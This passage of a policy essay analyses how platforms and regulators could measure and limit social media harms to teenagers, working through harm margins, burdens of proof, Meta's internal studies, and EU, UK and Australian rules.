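| C | +5% | 0.04 |

With the limit, the company would choose B instead of C. It would not have to choose A, the safest version, because the limit gives it no reason to reduce harm below the margin.

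A company could instead subtract a penalty for harm from each version's engagement score, but then a version that raised engagement enough could win however much harm it did. A limit on harm prevents this, but its cut-off is arbitrary: a worsening of 0.019 would be acceptable and one of 0.021 would not, whatever benefits came with them.

If x₀ is always the last version tested, small declines can add up, as they can when a new holdout starts every year. Medical statisticians call a similar problem "biocreep", in which each new drug is slightly worse than the one before. A regulator could prevent this on a platform by keeping the same x₀ for several years or by capping the total decline.

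Even a margin of 0.02 standard deviations can affect many people. If 10 per cent of teenagers score above the cut-off on a depression questionnaire and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a shift of that size pushes another 0.35 per cent of all teenagers above it, or 35,000 in a population of 10 million teenagers. Statisticians can calculate this number, but deciding whether it is tolerable is a political judgement.

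### How likely a harm has to be

Nobody knows the true value of the harm index, so regulators have to act under uncertainty. A simple rule is to act when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

p × B > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ B

Here p is the probability that the product causes the harm, B is the harm that acting would avert if it does, and C is the cost of acting, which people bear either way. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that autoplay is damaging teenagers' health by shortening their sleep:

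| Response | Cost per year | Harm averted per year | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn autoplay off by default | $1 million | $8 million | 12.5% |
| Remove autoplay altogether | $6 million | $10 million | 60% |

At 40 per cent, the evidence justifies changing the default but not removing the feature. This puts numbers on Bradford Hill's advice that the evidence required should depend on the consequences of being wrong.

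Estimating the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic. Someone has to value lost sleep and lost entertainment in the same units, and each side has a reason to exaggerate. A company that decides alone will tend to count its own lost revenue in full and leave out most of the harm, which falls on other people. B should include only harm that the remedy would undo. If half of the damage persisted after the company removed autoplay, B would fall to $5 million, and removal would cost more than the harm it undid, even if the harm were certain.

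### Trying a change before committing to it

The rule so far treats the decision as final, but a company can often try a change and reverse it. Suppose that, without a trial, the company would have to decide now whether to remove autoplay for the next three years. If the probability that autoplay causes the harm is 40 per cent, removing it would avert an average of $4 million of harm a year but cost $6 million, for a net annual loss of $2 million.

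Now suppose the company first turns autoplay off for a random half of teenagers for three months. The trial has an expected net cost of $250,000 in lost enjoyment and revenue, plus $250,000 for surveys. If autoplay is harmful, the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If autoplay is harmless, there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The company will remove the feature for three years only if the trial finds harm:

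| Outcome | Probability | Net benefit over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay is harmful and the trial detects it | 32% | +$12 million |
| Autoplay is harmless but the trial gives a false alarm | 3% | −$18 million |
| The company keeps autoplay | 65% | $0 |

The average benefit is $3.3 million, or $2.8 million after the cost of the trial. With these figures, a trial is worthwhile once the probability of harm reaches about 16 per cent, far below the 60 per cent needed to justify immediate removal.

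This advantage depends on being able to put the feature back. It also shrinks if the harm is irreversible, because some teenagers could develop lasting problems while the trial runs. Turning autoplay off for everyone would protect them sooner, but it would leave no comparison group for measuring whether the change had worked.

A trial is also worthless if no result would change the decision, so a company should record in advance what it will do about a bad result. Lubin and Gilbert suggest using Reward Reports, a form of documentation for AI systems that Gilbert helped develop. An expanded version would log who was responsible for each choice, why they made it, and what effects would lead the company to modify or reverse it.

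### Who has to prove what

Suppose the harm margin is 0.02 standard deviations, and evaluators survey 40,000 people in each group and measure a worsening of 0.012. The standard error is √(2/40,000), or about 0.0071.

If a regulator has to prove harm with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the measured worsening must exceed 1.96 × 0.0071, or 0.0139. The result of 0.012 falls short, so the company can carry on.

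If the company has to prove safety, it must show that the worsening is unlikely to exceed the margin. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the worsening is 0.012 + 1.645 × 0.0071, or about 0.024. That is above the margin of 0.02, so the company has to act.

The same data therefore leads to opposite decisions depending on where the burden of proof lies, as it would for any measured worsening between about 0.0084 and 0.0139. Failing to prove harm also does not show that a product is probably harmless. If evaluators had no prior expectation about the effect, this result would imply a 96 per cent chance that the product had made things at least slightly worse, and a 13 per cent chance that the worsening exceeded the margin.

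Each rule makes different mistakes. With 40,000 people per group, the chances that a company would have to act are:

| True worsening | Regulator must prove harm | Company must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 29% | 59% |
| 0.02 | 81% | 95% |

Requiring companies to prove safety, rather than regulators to prove harm, catches more harmful products but also penalises more harmless ones. However, it gives companies a reason to run larger, more precise tests. A company benefits from a small, imprecise test if the regulator has to prove harm, because with only 4,000 people per group, a true worsening of 0.02 would go undetected 86 per cent of the time. If the company has to prove safety, a test that small works against the company, since even a harmless product would fail 77 per cent of the time.

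Very large tests create the opposite problem. With 400,000 people per group, a worsening of 0.012 would be statistically significant, so a regulator could prove harm. But the upper bound would be 0.016, so the company could also prove that the harm was within the margin. A rule that requires proof of harm therefore needs to specify how much harm counts. Otherwise, companies will have to fix trivial effects because their tests are precise enough to detect them.

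Lubin and Gilbert mostly favour proof of harm, since their limits would apply only once evaluators had demonstrated harm. But they also want quarterly testing to ensure a product's overall effect does not get worse, which is closer to proof of safety. They leave the size of effect that would trigger action to whoever runs the scheme.

Drug regulation offers a compromise. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration began asking makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80 per cent increase in the risk of heart attacks and similar events before approval. If the evidence could not yet rule out a 30 per cent increase, they generally had to do so in a later trial. Platforms could similarly rule out a large increase in harm before launching a product, then rule out a smaller one as more people used it.

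### Duties that grow with the number of users

Lubin and Gilbert suggest duties that increase with a platform's monthly users, from a measurement plan at 1 million to enforceable quarterly assessments at 50 million. They want to avoid burdening start-ups while warning them what they will face if they grow. Lubin and Gilbert would also accept a simpler threshold, like the European Union's 10 per cent of the population.

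The scale makes statistical sense. If 2 per cent of people answer surveys, a platform with a million users could invite all of them and get only 10,000 answers in each of two groups. The smallest worsening it could reliably detect would be about 0.04, twice the margin in the example above, so enforcing that margin would mostly mean acting on random variation.

But the total number of users is a poor guide to who is at risk. An app with 8 million users, nearly all under 16, would only have to submit a plan, while a business network with 60 million adult users would face quarterly enforcement. Counting children separately would fix this.

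Monthly assessments, which begin at 100 million users, also produce more false alarms. If the results were independent, a harmless product would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year where the regulator had to prove harm, and a 78 per cent chance where the company had to prove safety. A regulator could wait for a second bad result before requiring a drastic change. Because ranking changes can take months to have their full effect, a good result in the first month is weak evidence.

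### Nine steps for running the scheme

Lubin and Gilbert list nine steps for building such a system, inside a company or under an outside body:

1. **Set goals.** Choose which structural harms to tackle, according to public urgency and whether good measures exist. They think teenagers' mental health already qualifies.
2. **Define the metrics.** Decide what goes into the harm index, how large an effect triggers intervention, and which groups evaluators must examine separately.
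3. **Set usage rules.** Choose the number of users at which review begins, and perhaps further duties for larger products.
4. **Build measurement tools.** Use surveys, mood measures, health devices or records of behaviour on the platform.
5. **Appoint the team.** Find evaluators who are independent of the product developers, and arrange oversight of their work.
6. **Write reporting rules.** Specify what the company has to disclose, so that others can check whether it is complying.
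7. **Plan mitigation.** Track whether the company's response to a bad result is sufficient.
8. **Plan escalation.** Decide what happens if the company does not respond, or if its response fails.
9. **Allow revisions.** Create a way to change the metrics, the triggers and the list of harms.

The trigger in step 2 is probably the most important choice, because it determines whether the later steps apply. Steps 7 and 8 are the least developed. Lubin and Gilbert do not set deadlines or say who would settle a dispute, so a company could spend years promising improvements. One solution would be to give the company a month to propose a fix and three months to show that the fix worked, with a rollback if it did not. The statutory penalties for refusing would depend on the country.

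An agency could set these rules before an injury occurs, whereas courts usually deal with injuries afterwards. Lala (2024), in *TikTok the Tortfeasor*, argues that an expert agency is better suited to harms from platform design because these harms are real but not yet fully understood. Another of Lala's reasons is that companies can escape liability when an injury is spread across many people. If an app makes 10 million teenagers slightly more depressed, hardly any of them could prove in court that the app caused their own depression.

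### From disclosure to rollback

A bad result does not always call for a drastic response. The options include:

| Response | What the company does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publishes the result | Users may be unable to avoid the harm |
| Optional tool | Offers a control that people can turn on | Few people may use it |
| New default | Turns protection on unless people decline it | Some will switch it off |
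| Targeted change | Alters or removes a feature for the affected group | Requires knowing which feature is responsible |
| Pause | Stops giving the new version to more people | Existing users remain exposed |
| Rollback | Returns everyone to the last tested version | Removes good changes along with bad ones |

Lubin and Gilbert think mandatory reporting alone might achieve much of what they want in the United States, because they assume clear public evidence of harm would push companies to change. Companies fear that outsiders will misuse the evidence. A senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its user research because people would misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. People have misread such research, including the age figures from Instagram's survey of bad experiences.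 Publishing the questions, sample sizes and margins of error would address this problem better than keeping the research secret.

Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, which prompts people to pause for ten minutes after a long session, shows how little an optional tool can do. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified in August 2026 that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up the excessive-use features, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*. If the feature gave each of those users ten more minutes of sleep, the average gain across all weekly teenage users would be 1.2 seconds.

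Volichenko's team argued for turning the feature on automatically for younger teenagers but did not get approval. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his explanation that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics covered how long and how often people used Meta's products. Volichenko added that several levels of management would have had to explain any large fall to their superiors. The well-being team could therefore reduce harm only if engagement did not fall too far, which is the reverse of Lubin and Gilbert's constraint.

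Meta made the feature a default for teenagers after it launched Teen Accounts in 2024. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected in court to the focus on one feature among many, Ortutay reports. Meta then agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026).

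In another case, Project Daisy, Facebook and Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on a post from everyone except the person who posted it. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), the change made likes less important to teenagers and improved their well-being, but reduced revenue and engagement. However, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that internal slides showed no change in overall measures of well-being. That year, the company let users choose whether to hide like counts. This was reasonable if hiding them had no benefit, but if it did improve well-being, the company chose a weak remedy to protect engagement.

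Meta also temporarily banned beauty filters whose effects people could not reproduce with make-up, but later relaxed the ban. A study it had commissioned from the University of Chicago suggested that beauty filters harmed teenage girls' mental health. Zuckerberg testified that forbidding people to make such filters "would be going too far", according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. In terms of the rule for acting, he treated restricting expression as a serious harm. Reasonable people could disagree, but only Meta had a say in the decision. Meta could have tested a less restrictive option than a ban, such as leaving the filters available but not recommending them to teenagers.

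### When nobody knows what caused a bad result

Suppose a company releases 60 updates in a quarter. Compared with a holdout group, users who received them spend 2 per cent more time on the app, and their depression scores are worse by 0.03 standard deviations. This exceeds the margin, but nobody knows which update caused it.

Evaluators should first check that the result is real, since a difference between the groups in who answered the survey could produce a false result. An outside event such as school exams is an unlikely explanation, because it would affect both groups. If the result holds up, Lubin and Gilbert would have the company return to the last tested version, which should stop the new harm without anyone having to explain it. The company would lose the extra engagement and any useful improvements, but it would need to keep security fixes.

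The company could then look for the cause with a factorial experiment, dividing the updates into eight bundles and giving each bundle to a random half of participants, independently of the others. With 80,000 participants, evaluators can compare 40,000 people who have any given bundle with 40,000 who don't, so they can test all eight at once without recruiting more people. Suppose they find that new notifications account for 0.025 of the worsening but only 0.3 points of the extra engagement. If the effects simply add up, the company could restore the other seven bundles, keep most of the extra engagement, and reduce the worsening to 0.005.

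If the harm arises only when notifications and autoplay are combined, evaluators can compare people who have both features, either one alone, or neither, with about 20,000 people in each group. But the experiment deliberately exposes some people to a suspected harm, so it needs stricter ethical review than an ordinary holdout. Researchers might restrict it to consenting adults, though a feature that harms teenagers may not affect adults the same way.

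A rollback can also fail. People may have formed habits that outlast the update, or the harm may come from a feature that was already in the old version. In the second case, the company would have to test older features too. Evaluators should keep measuring after a rollback to check whether it solved the problem.

### Emergency changes around the 2020 election

Meta has sometimes acted quickly on its own measurements. In the days after the US presidential election in November 2020, Facebook employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading rapidly. The New York Times reported that he approved an emergency change to the feed's ranking that gave more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers. This made mainstream outlets more prominent and highly partisan pages less so. The company made the change without waiting for a theory of why people believe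 false claims.

Some employees wanted to keep the change, but executives said they had always intended it to be temporary. Frances Haugen, a former employee who released thousands of internal documents, told the US Senate in 2021 that Facebook had restored its old settings after the election because it wanted growth back. Meta replied that it had kept some measures in place into February 2021 and had permanently stopped recommending political groups. It also said that the emergency tools were imprecise and that limiting live videos that might be about the election, for example, had held back many harmless ones.

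Ending an emergency measure can be consistent with the rule that justified starting it. A false claim about voting can do more damage during a disputed election, so a platform needs less certainty to justify a response with serious drawbacks. Once the danger passes, the same response may no longer be worthwhile. The weakness in Meta's approach was that it had published no threshold for starting or ending the measures, so outsiders could not tell whether it ended them because the risk had fallen or because they reduced engagement.

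Another experiment from that period suggests engagement did influence such decisions. Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict their answers, and ranked the "bad" posts lower. People saw fewer of them but also opened the app less often. According to the Times, the company then approved a weaker version that left more of these posts in the feed but did not reduce use. Measurement partly succeeded here, because user surveys led to a lasting change. But as with "Take a Break", the company accepted the improvement only once it no longer reduced engagement.

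### Project Mercury

Project Mercury, Meta's deactivation study, is the most disputed case of measurement that did not lead to action. In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in a court filing by lawyers for American school districts. The filing, described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), alleges that Meta cancelled further work and did not publish the findings.

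According to the filing, Meta decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One researcher disagreed and wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The filing alleges that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The documents were not public when the filing appeared in November 2025, and Meta said the plaintiffs had cherry-picked quotations.

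Andy Stone, Meta's communications director, said the people who felt better after leaving Facebook were those who already thought it was harming them, according to Morris's *Allegations against Meta*. Stone called this an expectation effect and said it showed nothing about the actual effect of using Facebook. LegalReader also quotes the explanation that the study, Mercury, was a pilot designed to overcome expectation effects. Stone said Meta did not continue the study because the pilot failed to overcome them.

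Meta's objection is serious. People know when they have stopped using Facebook, so researchers cannot give them a placebo. If they expect to feel better, they may report that they do. A week is also too short to show effects over several years. And Congress could not determine how Instagram affected teenage girls solely from a result about people who left Facebook.

But Stone overstated the case by saying the study revealed nothing about Facebook's effect. Expectations might explain all, some or none of the improvement. The finding was also consistent with published deactivation studies, although those have the same weakness. It should therefore have raised the estimated probability of harm, even though it could not prove harm.

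That would have been a good reason for a better study. Meta could have asked people beforehand what they expected and checked whether those who expected no benefit also felt better. It could also have randomly varied features that people barely notice, such as the number of notifications, and measured sleep as well as mood. Such tests could have shown whether the pilot's result was real, and they would have cost little compared with a permanent change to the product.

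Under Lubin and Gilbert's scheme, the pilot alone would probably not have justified a binding limit. But independent evaluators would have analysed the pilot and published the results, and Meta could not have ended the inquiry on its own. If Meta was right about expectation effects, the next study could have cleared its product.

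## Regulators' powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

Meta could end Project Mercury because no law required it to finish the study or publish the result. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia have since given regulators much more power over platforms. None of the three makes companies run randomised tests for harm, but each allows some intervention before scientists agree on how platforms affect people's health.

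| | European Union | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main regulator | European Commission | Ofcom | eSafety Commissioner |
| What it can observe | Risk assessments, audits, internal documents and data | Risk assessments, internal data, tests it requests, its own survey | Companies' compliance, its own study of children |
| What it can order | An end to breaches, which may require design changes | Compliance with safety duties and, from May 2027, an age limit | Removal of certain posts, compliance with an age limit |
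| Largest penalty | 6% of global turnover | 10% of global turnover | A$49.5 million under the age limit, imposed by a court |
| What it must prove | Poor assessment or mitigation of a foreseeable harm | Breach of a safety duty | Failure to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts |

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Just One More Video…* (Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt, Verfassungsblog, 2026) explains the two main ones. Article 34 requires each company to assess the "systemic risks" from the design or use of its service every year. These are the spread of illegal content and any "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, minors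 or people's wellbeing. Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, and these measures can include changing its recommender system.

A company must also assess a new feature before launching it if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. That resembles Lubin and Gilbert's test of a single large rollout, except that the company can do the assessment on paper.

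Every year an outside auditor checks whether the company has complied. The company chooses and pays the auditor, so it could favour a lenient one, although the Act limits what other business the two can do together. The Commission can also investigate directly by demanding internal documents, interviewing staff, inspecting offices and requiring a company to explain how its algorithms work.

Article 28 requires a high level of privacy and safety for minors. It also applies to platforms below the 45 million threshold, except those run by small companies. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the article recommend that platforms turn off autoplay and push notifications for minors by default, and never send minors notifications during core sleep hours.

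### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings about feeds and addictive design in 2026:

| Date | Service | Alleged problem | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks (including at night), adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make ranking less engagement-oriented |
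| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos | Give more weight to stated preferences, stop relying on viewing time, make controls easier to reach |

In the two addictive-design cases, the European Commission drew on the companies' risk assessments, internal data and replies to questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. Its announcement *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticises TikTok for disregarding how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Meta and adds that users can easily dismiss its time-management tools, even those it turns on by default for teenagers. Neither announcement mentions a randomised test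 of autoplay or infinite scroll on the platforms it covers.

The Commission has to show that a company failed to assess a foreseeable risk properly, not that its app reduces teenagers' sleep. Night-time use alone cannot prove an effect on sleep, but millions of minors using an app after midnight is a good reason to investigate. The allegation that the safeguards are ineffective needs stronger evidence, because it is a claim about their effects. Each company could answer it by publishing an A/B test in which teenagers with the safeguards slept longer than those without them.

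The DSA's standard is therefore lower than Lubin and Gilbert's, which requires proof of harm. The DSA also has no harm margin, so a company can't look up how much extra night-time use, or how large a rise in depression scores, would put it in breach.

### TikTok's rabbit holes

The November case concerns structural harm in almost the sense that Lubin and Gilbert defined it. The more a person watches a certain kind of video, the more of it TikTok's "For You" feed recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes this as potentially harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Each video on its own may comply with the rules. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called the case the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's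 engagement-based recommender.

TikTok had already acknowledged the problem in its 2025 risk assessment, which Isola examined in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026). The assessment discusses repeated exposure to what TikTok calls "Concentrated Content", but groups it with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok rated the whole category's risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them, so the ratings don't show how serious it considered repeated recommendations on their own.

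TikTok based the lower rating partly on its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against rabbit holes is software that spaces out similar videos that comply with the rules. As Isola points out, removals don't measure whether that software works. It would be more useful to compare the share of teenagers who receive, say, five videos about sadness within an hour with the software on and with it off.

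TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can reply before the Commission decides. The demand to stop relying on viewing time goes well beyond changing a default, because most people scroll past videos without pressing anything, and viewing time is the main sign of what they like. A feed based on stated preferences might be healthier, or might just be duller and send people to another app. The Commission would have a stronger case for the change if TikTok had to test it on a random group of users first.

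### Whether the law is clear enough

In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Julian Morgan accepts that the harm is real but argues that the findings against Meta may not survive in court, because a law has to be clear enough for companies to know in advance what could lead to a penalty. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention autoplay or infinite scroll, and Morgan doubts that a company could have worked out from them that it had to disable either.

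Meta and TikTok have known since July 2025 what the Commission expects for minors, because the guidelines under Article 28 name both features. This weakens the objection for teenagers' accounts, but it remains strong for adults' accounts. The Commission could have dealt with the objection for adults by using its power to publish guidelines on particular systemic risks.

Morgan thinks the preliminary findings make more sense as an opening offer. In the Commission's case against X, the fine came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, the Commission would decide the first TikTok case in July 2027 and the Meta case in December 2027, and appeals could take years more. A company can avoid this process by offering binding commitments, as TikTok did in December 2025 to settle a dispute over advertising transparency. Morgan worries that such deals are negotiated largely in private.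 They could still be a practical way to introduce accountability infrastructure, because a company could commit to running a year-long holdout and publishing the results on sleep without admitting that its product does harm.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the DSA gives outside researchers two ways to obtain data from the largest platforms. They can ask a company directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, they must apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then makes the request on their behalf. They must be studying systemic risks in the EU or measures to reduce them. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides the largest share of these requests. It is responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), because many technology companies have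 their European headquarters in Ireland.

Access to public data has worked poorly. Researchers report unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026). Companies have refused requests on the grounds that a project is not exclusively about systemic risks in the EU. In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. That December, it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide public data.

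Researchers have been able to request platforms' internal data since 29 October 2025. Almost seven months later, they had filed nearly 50 requests and none had received any data, according to a Commission official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The official said the process was improving, and regulators had just met the platforms to prepare for the first requests. Some delay is reasonable when the data is sensitive and the procedure is new, but a researcher who wanted to study a feature launched in October 2025 would still have been waiting in May 2026, and the company might have replaced the feature by then.

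The rules also require researchers to explain why they need particular data. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) notes that this is difficult because people who have never seen inside a company may not know what to ask for. Companies must now publish an overview of their data, which should help, but the rules do not settle which categories they must provide.

### Data without an experiment

Lubin and Gilbert predicted in 2023 that access alone would not reveal most structural harms. They compared such access to having drug-trial data that omits who took the drug.

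Suppose a platform gives autoplay to a random half of 10,000 teenagers. Those with autoplay average 7 hours 50 minutes of sleep, and the others average 8 hours. A researcher who receives everyone's sleep data, but not the group assignments, can calculate only the overall average of 7 hours 55 minutes. The researcher might compare heavy users with light ones and find a gap of 40 minutes, but much of that gap could have existed anyway. Another 10,000 records of the same kind would not solve this problem, because the researcher needs to know who had autoplay to find the ten-minute effect.

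The detailed rules for Article 40 partly address this criticism because they list A/B test results as an example of data that researchers can request, so a researcher could ask for the missing column. But Article 40 covers only data that a company already has. If TikTok tested autoplay and recorded watch time but not sleep, researchers could learn how autoplay affected watch time but not how it affected sleep. They can't make the company repeat the test to measure sleep. Lubin and Gilbert concluded that regulators would have to specify which outcomes to assess and have someone review the metrics.

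### What companies measure and what they publish

Lubin and Gilbert also wrote that, as far as they knew, platforms did not regularly or systematically assess effects on mental health. Documents released in American lawsuits suggest that companies know more about their users than this implies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *What US Lawsuits Reveal About Platform Design That DSA Reports Don’t* (2026) compares these documents with the risk assessments that TikTok and Meta published under the DSA in 2025. The assessments describe many safeguards for minors but provide very little information about how large the risks are or whether the safeguards work.

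TikTok's assessment presents screen-time tools as an important protection. According to the internal documents, 19 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 and 25 per cent of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 am. Leaders would approve screen-time tools only if they reduced time on the app by no more than 5 per cent, which is 12 minutes for someone who spends four hours a day on TikTok. The limit applied to an average, so some people could have cut back further, but TikTok's leaders, like Meta's managers, were limiting the loss of engagement rather than the harm.

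The documents also show why the number of people using a tool is a poor measure of its effect. Between 77 and 91 per cent of American users kept TikTok's default screen-time reminders on, while only 1.5 per cent turned on optional breaks. When TikTok showed people a separate reminder to take a break, more than 90 per cent skipped it in under five seconds. A company could cite the high share of users who kept the default reminders as a success, but people may leave a default on because it is easy to ignore.

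Meta's assessments describe tools that identify suspicious adults and protect minors from them. Plaintiffs cite internal figures showing that in three months of 2023, Instagram recommended adults suspected of inappropriate interactions with children to nearly 2 million minors. More than a fifth of those recommendations led to a follow request. If Meta had reported these numbers every year, regulators could have checked whether its tools were reducing them.

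Plaintiffs chose many of the documents to support their case, and the companies say they have not had a full chance to present other evidence. Some figures also need checking. The Institute reports that 10 million minors spend more than six hours a day on TikTok, and elsewhere describes minors who use it that much as the top 1 per cent. Both can be true only if TikTok has a billion users under 18, which is implausible. An independent auditor could resolve the discrepancy if given access to the original data, which readers of a court filing do not have.

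The Institute's comparison supports Lubin and Gilbert's main criticism, because companies that didn't have to report specific metrics published few useful ones. It also suggests that the problem is easier to fix than they feared, because much of the measurement already exists and the Commission can demand to see it. If the Commission issued guidelines in which it asked every platform for the same few figures, such as minors' use after midnight with and without each safeguard, the published assessments would be more informative and companies would know better what the law requires. Measuring effects on depression or sleep would still require new tests.

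### Ofcom's powers and its survey

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires companies to assess and reduce the risks that illegal content poses to all users and that harmful content poses to children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The Act focuses more on content than the DSA does, but it also requires companies assessing risks to children to consider features that affect how much children use the service, such as automatic play.

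Unlike researchers in the EU, Ofcom can require a company to generate information that does not yet exist. It can also require the company to carry out a specified test while officials watch remotely. Ofcom could arguably use these powers to have a company add a question about sleep to an A/B test. It would have to need the information for its duties under the Act, and a company might object that a survey of users' health goes too far. Even so, these powers are closer to what Lubin and Gilbert want than anything in Article 40.

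Ofcom must show that a company breached a duty, such as the duty to carry out a suitable risk assessment, but it does not have to show that the breach injured anyone.

Ofcom also collects evidence without the companies' help. In its Online Experiences Tracker, a repeated survey, it asks internet users aged 13 and over which potential harms they have come across in the past four weeks. The results can't be compared directly with Instagram's survey of bad experiences, which covered the past seven days. Someone who receives one unwanted sexual advance every four weeks would always be counted in Ofcom's survey but in only about a quarter of seven-day surveys.

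Like the Neely Center's index, the tracker can't show which design decision caused a problem, but Ofcom, unusually, can follow up. If the tracker showed a rise in unwanted contact on one app, Ofcom could ask the company for its recent product changes and test results.

### Britain's age limit

In June 2026 the British government announced that it would bar under-16s from social media. On 8 December it put the regulations before Parliament, to take effect on 26 May 2027 (Smalley, 2026, *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*). The regulations name 11 platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, Discord and Pinterest, and exempt messaging, music and educational apps. Ofcom will publish the full list of services in May. Companies that do not comply could be fined up to 10 per cent of global turnover (eNCA, 2026, *UK social media ban for under-16s set for May 2027*).

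The government's consultation drew more than 116,000 responses, and nine in ten parents supported a ban, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt confirms social media ban for under-16s*. This is evidence that the policy is popular, not that it will improve children's health. The government's month-long trial, described earlier, is more relevant to health because teenagers reportedly slept better. But one of the restrictions it tested was a night-time curfew, and if a curfew achieves most of the benefit, a ban is more restrictive than necessary.

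According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, Ofcom backed four kinds of age check in October 2026, and many adults will have to verify their age too. The data protection regulator reviewed 14 age-check providers and concluded that the checks need not threaten people's privacy.

The start date gives researchers more than five months to record how teenagers are doing before it. They could also compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds before and after May 2027. If 15-year-olds slept ten minutes longer afterwards and 16-year-olds slept four minutes longer, the limit might account for the six-minute difference. That would probably be an underestimate, because many 16-year-olds will have friends who have lost their accounts.

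### Australia's limit before scientific agreement

Australia acted first, and since 10 December 2025 it has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Because Parliament set the age, the eSafety Commissioner has to prove only that a company failed to take those steps, not that social media harms teenagers.

Scientists had not agreed that it does. In October 2024, more than 140 academics and other experts signed an open letter calling an age limit too blunt a response. Bak-Coleman and colleagues still saw no consensus in 2026 and warned that corrective action may not work without an understanding of cause and effect.

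The Australian government has compared the social media age limit to minimum drinking ages, as reported in iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is fair with regard to enforcement, because a drinking age can reduce harm even though many teenagers break it. But it is weaker with regard to evidence, because scientists understand how alcohol affects teenage drivers much better than they understand how Instagram affects teenagers' moods.

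### What the Australian evaluation has found

The eSafety Commissioner is tracking the results through a two-year study that has surveyed more than 4,000 people, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). The researchers ran a baseline survey in November and December 2025 and repeated it in March and April 2026. Julie Inman Grant, the Commissioner when the limit began, said the evaluation would look at compliance and at outcomes such as sleep, antidepressant use and school results.

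At baseline, 52.4 per cent of children aged 10 to 15 had an account on at least one restricted platform. The figure in the follow-up was 42.1 per cent of 803 children, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 3.4 percentage points either way. The study has no comparison group, but few explanations other than the law would account for a fall of ten points in about four months. The law probably reduced account ownership, though the share of children with accounts was still about four-fifths of the baseline figure.

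A more widely reported figure is that 81.5 per cent of the children had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks. The law restricts accounts rather than viewing, so this figure does not measure evasion. Only 42.1 per cent had an account, so at least 39 per cent must have used a platform without one of their own. Some probably watched YouTube without logging in, which is legal, and others may have borrowed a parent's account. Watching without an account removes some risks, such as messages from strangers, but it may also remove the safety settings that platforms apply to teenagers.

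There is little sign so far that children have moved to AI chatbots instead. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in chatbot use. Nearly 22 per cent of children were using Pinterest, which Australia's limit did not initially cover but Britain plans to include in its own.

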